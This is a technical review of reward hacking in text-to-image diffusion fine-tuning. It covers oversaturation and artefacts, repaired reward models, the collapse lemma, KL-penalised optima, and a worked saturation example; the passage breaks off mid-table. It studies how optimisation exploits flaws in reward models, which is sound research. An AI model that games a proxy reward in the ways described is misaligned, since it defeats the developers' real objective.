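To test the blind spot directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one image free of artefacts and the other flawed. A reward model received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed image higher.

| Reward | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
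| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM (match to prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of experiments. HPS is therefore no better than chance at spotting artefacts, and the aesthetic predictor is slightly worse than chance, so training on it could push a model towards flawed pictures. The object detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it gave both images the same score in the other 143, and a tie provides no training signal to make the flawed picture less probable than the clean one.

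ArtifactReward, the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own repair. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and turns the probabilities of the two possible answers into a score:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the question given to the vision-language model, without retraining the model. An automatic procedure collected the images that the model misjudged under the current wording, had a language model reflect on the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the human labels. One resulting instruction mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and has the model ignore deliberate artistic styles, but it does not mention saturation.

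The accuracy of 0.80 may be an overestimate, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether any of the images used to improve the wording also appear in the 202 pairs. ArtifactReward also scored the flawed image higher in 39 of those pairs.

### Realism and looks at two model sizes

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the earlier rewards and retrained Janus-Pro in two sizes, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (1B and 7B). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the realism and aesthetic quality of the pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some world knowledge. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the correct answer is mooncakes.

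| Reward used in training | 1B realism | 1B aesthetic | 7B realism | 7B aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

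Training on HPS alone raised judged realism in the 1B model and lowered it in the 7B model, bringing the two from very different starting points to nearly the same level, 0.452 and 0.475. HPS may pull any generator towards a particular style, which would improve a weak generator and damage a strong one. Another possibility is that the improvement at 1B depends on the judge. Scores on EvalAlign, which measures faithfulness with a different model, fell slightly after HPS training, from 0.764 to 0.757 at 1B and from 0.869 to 0.854 at 7B.

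HPS and the detector each lowered realism at 7B when used alone, but together they raised it slightly above the base model's. This supports using reward ensembles, although the gain is small and might not appear in a repeat run.

ArtifactReward raised realism much more, but lowered the aesthetic score in every row where HPS was also a reward. Hong and colleagues regard the lower aesthetic score as an expected trade-off, because the pictures no longer have exaggerated colours. They show sample pictures with more natural colour, but they do not measure saturation, and all their scores for the tuned models come from automatic judges. The gains from ArtifactReward also appear on EvalAlign, where adding it to HPS raised faithfulness to 0.930 at 1B and 1.068 at 7B.

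### A second reward beside HPS

Training FLUX.1-dev with HPS alone has the same reputation for oversaturation. In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier method, DanceGRPO, for the finding that people do not prefer the overly saturated pictures this training produces. Their own method changes how GRPO explores by merging late denoising steps, where added noise makes little difference to the picture, into larger steps that produce more varied results. They compared it with five related methods over 300 training iterations, first with HPS as the only reward and then with HPS and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

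| Method | HPS (HPS only) | CLIP (HPS only) | HPS (both rewards) | CLIP (both rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.311 | 0.388 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.331 | 0.389 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.358 | 0.365 | 0.342 | 0.384 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 0.399 |
| TempFlowGRPO | 0.382 | 0.357 | 0.310 | 0.388 |
| GranularGRPO | 0.385 | 0.355 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| E-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.382 | 0.401 |

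When HPS is the only reward, the ranking of methods by HPS is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by CLIP, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. Six algorithms lie on roughly the same curve, which suggests that the trade-off between the two scores comes from HPS and not from any one algorithm.

However, the algorithm can affect how much damage a given gain in HPS causes, even when the reward stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of E-GRPO that merged denoising steps in fixed pairs instead of adaptively, HPS again reached 0.382, the same as TempFlowGRPO, but CLIP fell to 0.290 instead of 0.357.

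With CLIP added as a reward alongside HPS, E-GRPO kept most of its HPS gain (0.071 of 0.080), and its CLIP score rose above the base model's. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not training rewards, also rose more than they did with HPS alone. But TempFlowGRPO's HPS score did not improve at all with both rewards.

The effect of the second reward, CLIP, on colour is less clear. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so an oversaturated picture of the right object can still score well. Once CLIP is a training reward, a higher CLIP score is also no longer an independent check. Zhang and colleagues show sample pictures but report neither a saturation measure nor human ratings. They describe reward design as a critical bottleneck and call for better reward models.

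### Calibrated rewards in 2024

The idea of repairing the reward is older than the current methods. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, worked with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked whether a reward model could distinguish the requested picture from similar ones. Given the prompt "a photo of two dogs", their method, TextNorm, also scores the picture against prompts such as "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". The calibrated reward compares the score for the real prompt $c$ with the scores for the alternatives $c_1,\dots,c_m$:

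$$r_{\text{norm}}(x, c) = \frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is an adjustable constant. If the picture scores nearly as well for "three dogs" as for "two dogs", the calibrated reward is low.

Kim and colleagues did not discuss colour, but the formula implies that TextNorm removes any colour bonus that does not depend on the prompt. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b(x)$ to vivid pictures whatever the prompt, so that $r(x,c) = a(x,c) + b(x)$. Every term in the fraction then contains the factor $e^{b(x)/\tau}$, which cancels. Unfortunately, TextNorm also removes any credit for sharpness or correct anatomy that does not depend on the prompt.

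The method also averaged the calibrated scores of ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts subtracted a penalty when the two disagreed. Kim and colleagues tested it on 27,500 images that people had labelled as matching or not matching their prompts, measuring the chance that a randomly chosen matching image outscored a non-matching one. For prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, this chance rose from 73% with PickScore to 81% with the full method. Combining the two models helped more than calibration did. Across the benchmark, calibration alone raised PickScore from 76% to 78%, and combining the models raised the figure to 82%.

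Kim and colleagues then had people compare pictures from models tuned on these rewards. When they tuned on a fixed set of high-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons as it lost for matching the prompt, with similar image quality. When they used DDPO, which generates new pictures throughout training, the match to the prompt improved even more, but image quality got worse. They suspect that quality fell because they had set TextNorm's parameters using labels from annotators who mainly judged the match to the prompt. The cancellation above is another possible reason why stronger optimisation exposed a weakness in the repaired reward.

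### A metric for colour fidelity

Fang and colleagues define colour fidelity as how closely a picture preserves the natural colours of real photography when the prompt asks for a realistic style. To train a metric for it, they collected 189,490 photographs in 12 categories, including people, food and night scenes, and had a vision-language model caption each one. Image generators then produced six versions from each caption, with guidance scales of 7.5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because higher scales saturate colours more, each photograph and its six versions form a ranked group of seven. The dataset contains about 1.33 million images from 11 generators.

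The metric is a version of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL that gives each image a score $r_i$. Fang and colleagues trained it to put each group in the right order. The difficulty is that a rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth estimate:

$$\hat{R}_i = 1 + \sum_{j} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_j - r_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when image $j$ scores well above image $i$ and close to 0 when it scores well below, so the sum roughly counts the images that outrank $i$. Training minimised the squared difference between this estimate and the true rank, which puts the photograph first and the image with the highest guidance last.

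The study tested the scorer on two sets of 5,000 image pairs. In the first, the two images were generated at neighbouring guidance scales, and the scorer had to choose the one with lower guidance. In the second, it had to choose a photograph over a generated version. The study also collected over 20,000 human ratings of 6,690 generated images, covering sharpness, lighting, saturation and overall colour realism.

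| Scorer | Correct, neighbouring guidance scales | Correct, photograph vs generated | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 44.3% | 42.7% | 0.63 |
| MPS | 44.4% | 46.2% | 0.67 |
| PickScore | 51.4% | 48.5% | 0.71 |
| HPSv3 | 57.5% | 58.3% | 0.74 |
| Colour fidelity metric | 83.6% | 80.1% | 0.85 |

The paired tests are biased towards the new metric, because it was trained on groups built in the same way. The comparison with human ratings is fairer, and there the new metric still leads HPSv3, but only modestly. HPSv3's correlation of 0.74 is surprisingly high for a model criticised for favouring unrealistic colour. Perhaps strong guidance spoils a picture in several ways, and HPSv3 detects some of them. It fails most clearly when two pictures differ only slightly, which matters for tuning because a generator improves through many small steps.

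When Fang and colleagues applied the metric to existing generators, the reward-tuned model from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* scored highest (9.05). Its developers used text descriptions to adjust the reward during training, to try to make pictures more realistic. Reward tuning therefore does not have to reduce colour fidelity. Playground v2.5, which emphasises aesthetic quality, scored lower.

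Fang and colleagues also used the metric to correct pictures during generation, without any training. The metric's attention map $a(u,v)$ shows where in the picture the colours look unnatural, and the sampler lowers the guidance scale there:

$$s_t(u,v) = s_0\,\big[1 - \lambda\,\alpha(t)\,a(u,v)\big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the usual scale, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha(t)$ makes the correction fade as denoising proceeds. Real photographs had an average saturation of 0.33, and the correction narrowed the gap to that figure from 0.15 to 0.07 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.09 to 0.02 for PixArt-Σ and from 0.14 to 0.03 for Hunyuan-DiT. FID and the match to the prompt improved a little or stayed about the same. The location of the correction mattered, since lowering guidance equally across the whole picture made the pictures match their prompts less well and moved them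 further from natural saturation than before. An attention map from HPSv3 also helped, but less.

Fang and colleagues show that a colour metric can reduce oversaturation caused by guidance. They never used the metric as a training reward, so their results do not show that it would stay reliable if a model were trained to maximise it.

### A reward that keeps learning

If optimisation keeps finding new weaknesses in a reward, another option is to keep retraining the reward. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, did this with a method called Adv-GRPO. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model, on PickScore, and compared its pictures with high-quality reference pictures. Whenever the average score of the generated pictures exceeded that of the references, they treated it as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image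 network. The retraining minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log\big(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big]$$

where $R$ acts as the probability that a picture is a reference. The first term rewards PickScore for recognising references and the second for recognising generated pictures. An exploit that raises the score therefore works only until the next round of retraining teaches PickScore to recognise it.

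After 1,000 iterations, the tuned model's PickScore was 22.78, compared with 22.82 for ordinary Flow-GRPO and 21.70 for the base model, so the method kept nearly all of the gain. In comparisons by 12 trained evaluators, the tuned model's images beat Flow-GRPO's on quality 70% of the time. This is some of the better evidence for repairing rewards, because people did the judging and the two models had nearly the same PickScore.

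Even after the repair, Mao and colleagues found that tuning on PickScore tended to lower image quality compared with the untuned model, and they conclude that some of the bias remains. The generated pictures also outscored the references throughout training, which by their own criterion is a sign of reward hacking.

Mao and colleagues had more success when they dropped PickScore altogether. They trained a small classifier to separate reference images from generated ones, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on images without human ratings. Evaluators preferred the tuned model to the untuned one on image quality, aesthetics and prompt match, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. Mao and colleagues list "richer color saturation" among its advantages. The references were generated by another model, Qwen-Image, rather than taken from photographs, so an adversarial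 reward of this kind steers towards the colours of whatever references it is given.

### Do the repairs survive longer training?

None of these experiments trained against a repaired reward for long enough to settle the question, because none reached the point where the reward failed or showed that it never would. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 300 iterations, Mao and colleagues at 1,000, and Hong and colleagues at about 3,000 steps, though these counts are not directly comparable across models and batch sizes. Kim and colleagues used a form of early stopping, ending each run at the earliest checkpoint where the most pictures outscored the base model's.

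In the meantime, fixing one flaw often introduced another. The object detector reduced the pull towards striking colour but led to plain scenes, and TextNorm under DDPO improved the match to the prompt but lowered image quality. Combining rewards makes hacking harder, since an image has to satisfy all of them at once, but may only delay it. Even the 39 flawed images that ArtifactReward scored above their clean partners would be enough for hacking if they shared a feature that the generator could learn to reproduce.

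The colour fidelity metric would make a good test case because we can predict its likely weakness. All the generated images in its training data were made with guidance scales of 7.5 or more, and Fang and colleagues note that low guidance gives faded colours. The metric has therefore learned to penalise too much colour, but its training data included few examples of too little, so a generator tuned on it for long enough might produce grey images.

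## The view that maximising reward without a constraint is at fault

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that better rewards cannot prevent collapse. Clark and colleagues blamed gaps in the reward, whereas Jena and colleagues use a short proof to argue that the fault lies in the objective itself, which is to maximise the average score.

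### The collapse lemma

Fix a prompt and let $p$ be any distribution over pictures. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that any picture can earn, the average reward under $p$ falls short of it by

$$r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\big(r_{\max} - r(x)\big)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every picture that $p$ can produce earns $r_{\max}$. If only one picture $x^*$ earns $r_{\max}$, the best distribution produces $x^*$ every time.

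Jena and colleagues get the same result with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each picture contributes $p(x)\,(r(x)-\nu)$ to the objective. If $r(x)$ is below $\nu$, the objective is highest when $p(x)=0$. If $r(x)$ is above $\nu$, raising $p(x)$ would always increase the objective, so the total probability would exceed 1. Therefore $\nu$ must equal the highest reward, and only pictures with that reward have nonzero probability.

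Because the proof assumes nothing about the tuning algorithm or the kind of reward, Jena and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward. The lemma allows $p$ to be any distribution, whereas a real generator has limited weights and may never reach the extreme. The team still saw a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of add-on weights.

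### Reward dropout

Clark and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of the reward model during tuning. Their models collapsed even with dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues explain why. Let $u$ be the random pattern of switched-off parts and $r_u$ the reward that remains. Because $u$ does not depend on the picture, the model in effect maximises the average over patterns,

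$$\tilde r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(x)\big]$$

which is another fixed reward, so the lemma applies to it too. It applies equally to a larger reward model, or to a weighted sum of several.

But $\tilde r$ need not have the same highest-scoring picture as the original reward. An exploit that works on the full network may fail on most of the copies with dropped units, and averaging would then lower its score. By this argument, dropout cannot preserve variety, but it might still lead to a better-looking picture. The lemma also assumes a fixed reward, so it does not cover the method of Mao and colleagues, who kept retraining theirs.

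### Loss of variety and bad pictures

Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as a model "only producing a very small subset of samples", which is what the lemma is about. They also describe hacked pictures as having overly saturated textures, which the proof does not cover. If the reward were a careful human judgement, the lemma would still hold, and the model would make one excellent picture per prompt, which users would find repetitive but not garish.

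Sameness leads to ugliness only if the proxy's highest-scoring picture is a bad one. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of a hackable reward, which comes from earlier work. A proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base model. The lemma identifies the maximising model, but whether that model is worse than the base depends on the true objective.

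The two failures can also occur separately. Many pictures tie for the highest colourfulness score, since shuffling a picture's pixels does not change its score. Jena and colleagues allow for ties in their proof, and the best distribution can divide its probability among the tied pictures in any way, but they assume that few pictures tie. A model that maximises colourfulness could generate a different scatter of coloured dots every time, so its pictures would vary widely pixel by pixel but none would be usable.

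The reverse happened in Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run on PickScore, where different seeds gave nearly identical pictures but the quality scores held up. More often the failures occur together. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) shows pictures from four checkpoints of a model tuned for aesthetic score. As the score rose, the pictures stopped matching the prompts and turned into abstract textures, and their backgrounds converged on similar patterns.

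The lemma also has difficulty explaining over-optimisation when many pictures tie for the highest reward. A reward based on an object detector can give the maximum score to every picture that contains the right objects, and the lemma gives no reason to expect one of these pictures over another. Yet *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking is typically worse with checkable rewards of this kind than with human-preference rewards, and that it produces missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures. One possible reason is that the detector makes fewer mistakes on plain scenes, so they are the easiest way to reach the maximum score. The fault would then lie in the reward or the path of training, which the lemma doesn't cover.

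Jena and colleagues are right that a fixed reward with a single top-scoring picture cannot preserve variety by itself. But their claim that deficient rewards are not to blame goes too far if reward hacking includes garish colour, because a bad picture can score highest only if the reward scores it wrongly.

### Rewards learned from limited data

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect the highest-scoring picture to be bad. Developers fit a reward model to $n$ examples with known ratings, usually drawn from a distribution like the one the generator learned from. Under mild conditions, the reward model's average squared error on that distribution is small, with an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound does not extend to pictures outside the distribution.

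Without a constraint, optimisation searches everywhere for the highest score, including places where the reward model is only extrapolating. Some of the reward model's errors there will be large and positive, and optimisation finds those. This is the premise missing from the collapse lemma.

Uehara and colleagues tested the argument on short DNA sequences. The true reward was how strongly each sequence binds to a human protein, which they knew. They trained a diffusion model and a reward model, tuned the diffusion model on the learned reward, and looked up the true reward of the sequences it generated.

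| Method | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No penalty, late steps only | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Reward guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Uehara and colleagues' penalised method | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the model generated the same sequence every time, with a perfect learned reward and a true reward of 0.76. With the penalty, the learned reward was 0.01 lower and the true reward 0.12 higher. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation, because the learned reward could be compared with the true one.

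The collapsed model was still much better than the base model, whose sequences averaged 0.45 on the learned reward. That figure should be close to their true average, because the reward model was accurate on that kind of sequence. By He and colleagues' definition, this run was therefore not a case of hacking. There are only 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences, so much less is left unexplored than with images. For Stable Diffusion, Uehara and colleagues had no true reward to check and relied on the aesthetic score, the KL divergence and sample pictures.

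The argument also assumes that the reward model and the generator learned from similar data. If they did not, staying near the base model does not keep the pictures within the range where the reward is reliable. For example, the highest-rated pictures in the LAION aesthetic predictor's training data are mostly artwork, so a generator of plain photographs may start out producing pictures of a kind the predictor was trained on only rarely. Reward models can also be wrong about familiar pictures, as Fang and colleagues' recoloured photographs show.

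An alternative, called pessimism, is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) recommends it when the only information about the reward is a fixed set of rated examples. In principle, pessimism lets the fine-tuned model move far from the base model wherever the reward is reliable.

### The solution of the penalised objective

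The KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows what the ideal tuned model would do. Write $q$ for the base model's distribution, $p$ for the tuned model's and $\beta$ for the penalty weight. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Since $r(x) = \beta \log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

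The denominator does not add up to 1 over all pictures, so it is not a distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z\,p^*(x)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$. The best tuned model is therefore the base model with each picture's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaled. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this derivation in full.

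He and colleagues compare two pictures under this distribution:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

A small difference in reward can have a large effect. If $x_1$ scores 0.1 higher than $x_2$, a penalty weight of 0.05 makes it 7.4 times as probable relative to $x_2$ as it was under the base model. At a weight of 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. If the reward wrongly ranks the worse picture higher, the tuned model still favours it, though less strongly than it would without the penalty. And if two pictures deserve the same score but the base model rarely makes one of them, the tuned model will rarely make it either. He and colleagues infer that only pictures with misleading scores need a penalty.

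As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the single highest-scoring picture, which recovers the lemma. Uehara and colleagues point out that for any positive $\beta$, a picture to which the base model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, so the limit is the highest-scoring picture the base model can make. With no penalty ($\beta = 0$), the optimum is the highest-scoring picture anywhere, including pictures unlike anything natural. The distinction is probably less sharp in practice, because a diffusion model usually gives an absurd picture a tiny probability rather than zero, and the reward can outweigh that tiny probability if the penalty is weak enough.

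### A worked example with saturation

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the saturation $s$ of the base model's pictures follows a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$. The proxy reward is saturation itself, and people like 0.45 best. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{s/\beta}$ moves its mean and leaves its spread alone:

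$$\text{mean} = 0.40 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

For the true value, take minus the squared distance from 0.45 in units of 0.05, averaged over the pictures.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Mean saturation (the proxy) | KL from base model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.40 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.125 | −1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | −1 |
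| 0.025 | 0.50 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.0125 | 0.60 | 8 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 12.5 | −17 |

If $D$ is the KL divergence, the true value follows the curve

$$V(D) = -\big(\sqrt{2D}-1\big)^2 - 1$$

Plotted against $D$, picture quality climbs steeply from −2, peaks at $D=0.5$, is back at −2 by $D=2$ and keeps falling. The proxy rises throughout, so it does not show where the peak is. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a developer who reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective would still get worse pictures than the base model's.

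About 16% of the base model's pictures have a saturation above 0.45, so the best setting produces pictures like some the base model already makes. Only about one in 3.5 million of the base model's pictures is above 0.65, whereas half of the tuned model's pictures are at the weakest penalty. A learned reward would have almost no data on pictures that saturated. The spread of saturation is 0.05 in every row, so the pictures become garish without becoming more alike in saturation.

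Suppose instead that the reward is the true value, with a penalty weight of 0.02. The mean becomes 0.4495 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.005, so nearly every picture has the saturation people like best. This is the kind of collapse the lemma describes, but the true value is −0.01, which is almost perfect. The model's KL divergence from the base is 2.3, slightly more than that of the model in the table that scored −2, so distance from the base is not harmful in itself. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, derive the general formulas for a normal distribution with a quadratic reward, although they attribute reward hacking under reward guidance to the approximations that samplers make.

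If the reward depends only on saturation, two whole pictures with equal saturation also get the same multiplier, so the tuned model keeps their relative odds. At a saturation of 0.65, it makes the same mix of pictures as the base model would, which might be mostly flower beds, neon signs and posters. The ideal solution therefore shifts the subjects and styles of the pictures as well as their colours, instead of just raising the saturation of the photographs the model already makes.

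### How far a KL penalty can be trusted

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the penalty in general terms, with language models in mind. It writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. Weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if $V$ has no upper limit, $V$ and $X$ are independent, and both have light tails (extreme values are very rare).

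With heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, outputs with a proxy reward above some large $t$ are rare but not extremely rare. A model that produces them with probability $c/t$ raises its average proxy reward by about $c$, and its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. The model can therefore reach any average proxy reward while staying close to the base model, and its true value may be no higher.

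The two language reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. An image generator would have a similarly large KL divergence if it made a bizarre picture that the base model almost never makes. A moderate increase in saturation across all pictures produces a much smaller divergence, 0.5 in the example above.

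The example also has light tails, yet its true value falls as the penalty weakens. Independence fails here because the gap between the proxy and the true value widens steadily with saturation past the peak. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence does not seem to hold in practice. For oversaturation, the lack of independence looks like a more serious problem than heavy tails, because the colourfulness score has a ceiling and so cannot produce unlimited rewards.

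### Extensions since 2025

The collapse lemma describes only the end point of optimisation. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, describe the path for one method, in which the model generates pictures, trains on them with a weight $w(x)$ that favours high rewards, and repeats. If it learns perfectly in each round, then after $N$ rounds its distribution is

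$$q_N(x) \propto w(x)^N\,q(x)$$

This distribution concentrates on a single picture as $N$ grows, provided that one picture has the highest weight. With $w(x) = e^{\tau r(x)}$, the result is the reweighted distribution with $\beta = 1/(N\tau)$. More training therefore has the same effect as a weaker penalty, even though the method has no penalty. In the saturation example with $\tau = 2$, the mean reaches 0.45 after ten rounds and 0.65 after fifty.

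*Beyond the Dirac Delta* examines why penalised training may lose more variety than the formula predicts. The penalty acts only on pictures the current model generates, so once the model stops making some kind of picture, the penalty cannot bring it back. To counter this, Liu, Li and colleagues add a reward for differing from the other pictures in the group, and offer a proof that this leaves the optimal model unchanged. However, their sum over the denoising steps reduces to a bonus for variety in the finished pictures, which would normally change the optimum. That change seems desirable, because without the penalty, an unchanged optimum would still be a single picture.

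A penalty can also fail outright below a certain strength. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) studies generators that make a picture in one step, with a KL penalty added up over all noise levels. In a simplified case, the generator collapses onto the rewarded cluster of outputs whenever the penalty weight $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau \le \frac{\gamma\,(1-\sigma^2)}{2\mu^2\,\ln(1/\sigma^2)}$$

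where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the cluster's centre and variance, and $\gamma$ is the speed at which noise is added. The exact reweighted distribution has no such threshold, because every picture that the base model can make keeps some probability at any positive $\beta$. Theory about the ideal solution therefore does not carry over automatically to every generator and penalty that developers call KL-regularised.

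The most direct response to the lemma is to change the form of the objective. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, start from the fact that expected reward is linear in the distribution. A half-and-half mixture of two models scores exactly halfway between them, so mixing never beats the better one. They add a term $\mathcal{R}(p)$ that measures the whole set of generated pictures and is convex, which means that mixing two sets can lower it below the average of the two. The solution has the familiar form, with an effective reward in place of $r$:

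$$r_{\text{eff}}(x;p) = r(x) - \lambda\,\frac{\delta\mathcal{R}}{\delta p}(p,x)$$

The last factor is the rate at which $\mathcal{R}$ changes when the model produces $x$ slightly more often. A picture's reward now depends on what else the model produces, so the lemma no longer applies. An earlier paper, *Flow Density Control* (2025), also allows objectives other than expected reward and penalties other than KL.

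On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Passaro and colleagues report up to 29% more diversity than KL-regularised tuning at matched reward. Whether such a term helps with colour depends on what it measures. In the saturation example with a penalty weight of 0.01, adding a bonus for the variance of saturation, small enough for a solution to exist, widens the spread but leaves the mean at exactly 0.65. A term that measures the Fréchet distance from the base model does pull the mean back, to 0.45 at $\lambda = 8$. But a plain KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 gives the same distribution, and finding the right $\lambda$ still requires knowing which saturation people prefer.

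## The view that the optimisation algorithm is at fault

A perfect method would produce the reweighted distribution for a given reward and penalty weight. Practical methods only approximate it, and some researchers blame the approximations for garish and repetitive pictures. On this view, two algorithms that maximise the same reward can degrade images by different amounts, because the algorithm itself causes some of the damage.

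An algorithm that raises the reward slowly usually produces better pictures after 1,000 steps than a fast one, just as an early checkpoint looks better than a late one. A fair comparison of algorithms therefore has to use the same reward model and stop at the same reward level.

### One-sample estimates in reward guidance

The most precise argument for this view concerns reward guidance, which leaves the model's weights alone. Dandapanthula and Boffi start from the reweighted distribution, written as the base model's probability times $e^{\lambda r(x)}$, so that $\lambda$ is the inverse of the penalty weight $\beta$. To sample from it exactly, the sampler must push the noisy picture at every step along the gradient of

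$$\log h_t(x) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big]$$

In their notation, time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. The average is over every finished picture $X_1$ that the noisy picture $x$ could still become. Nobody can compute it exactly for an image model, so most methods estimate it from a few possible finished pictures, often just one. With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push becomes the gradient of $\lambda r(X_1)$, which is $\lambda$ times the reward of that sample.

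The simplification matters most in the early steps. The exact push starts gently because a very noisy picture could still become many different pictures, and the remaining steps will also raise its reward. The one-sample method instead pushes at every step as if its current guess were the final picture.

Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the consequences for a base model whose outputs follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, and a reward $-(x-a)^2$ that is highest at a target $a$. The results depend only on the product $u = \lambda v$:

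| Method | Share of the distance to the target that the mean covers | Share of the variance left | Both at $u=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\dfrac{2u}{1+2u}$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+2u}$ | 0.8 and 0.2 |
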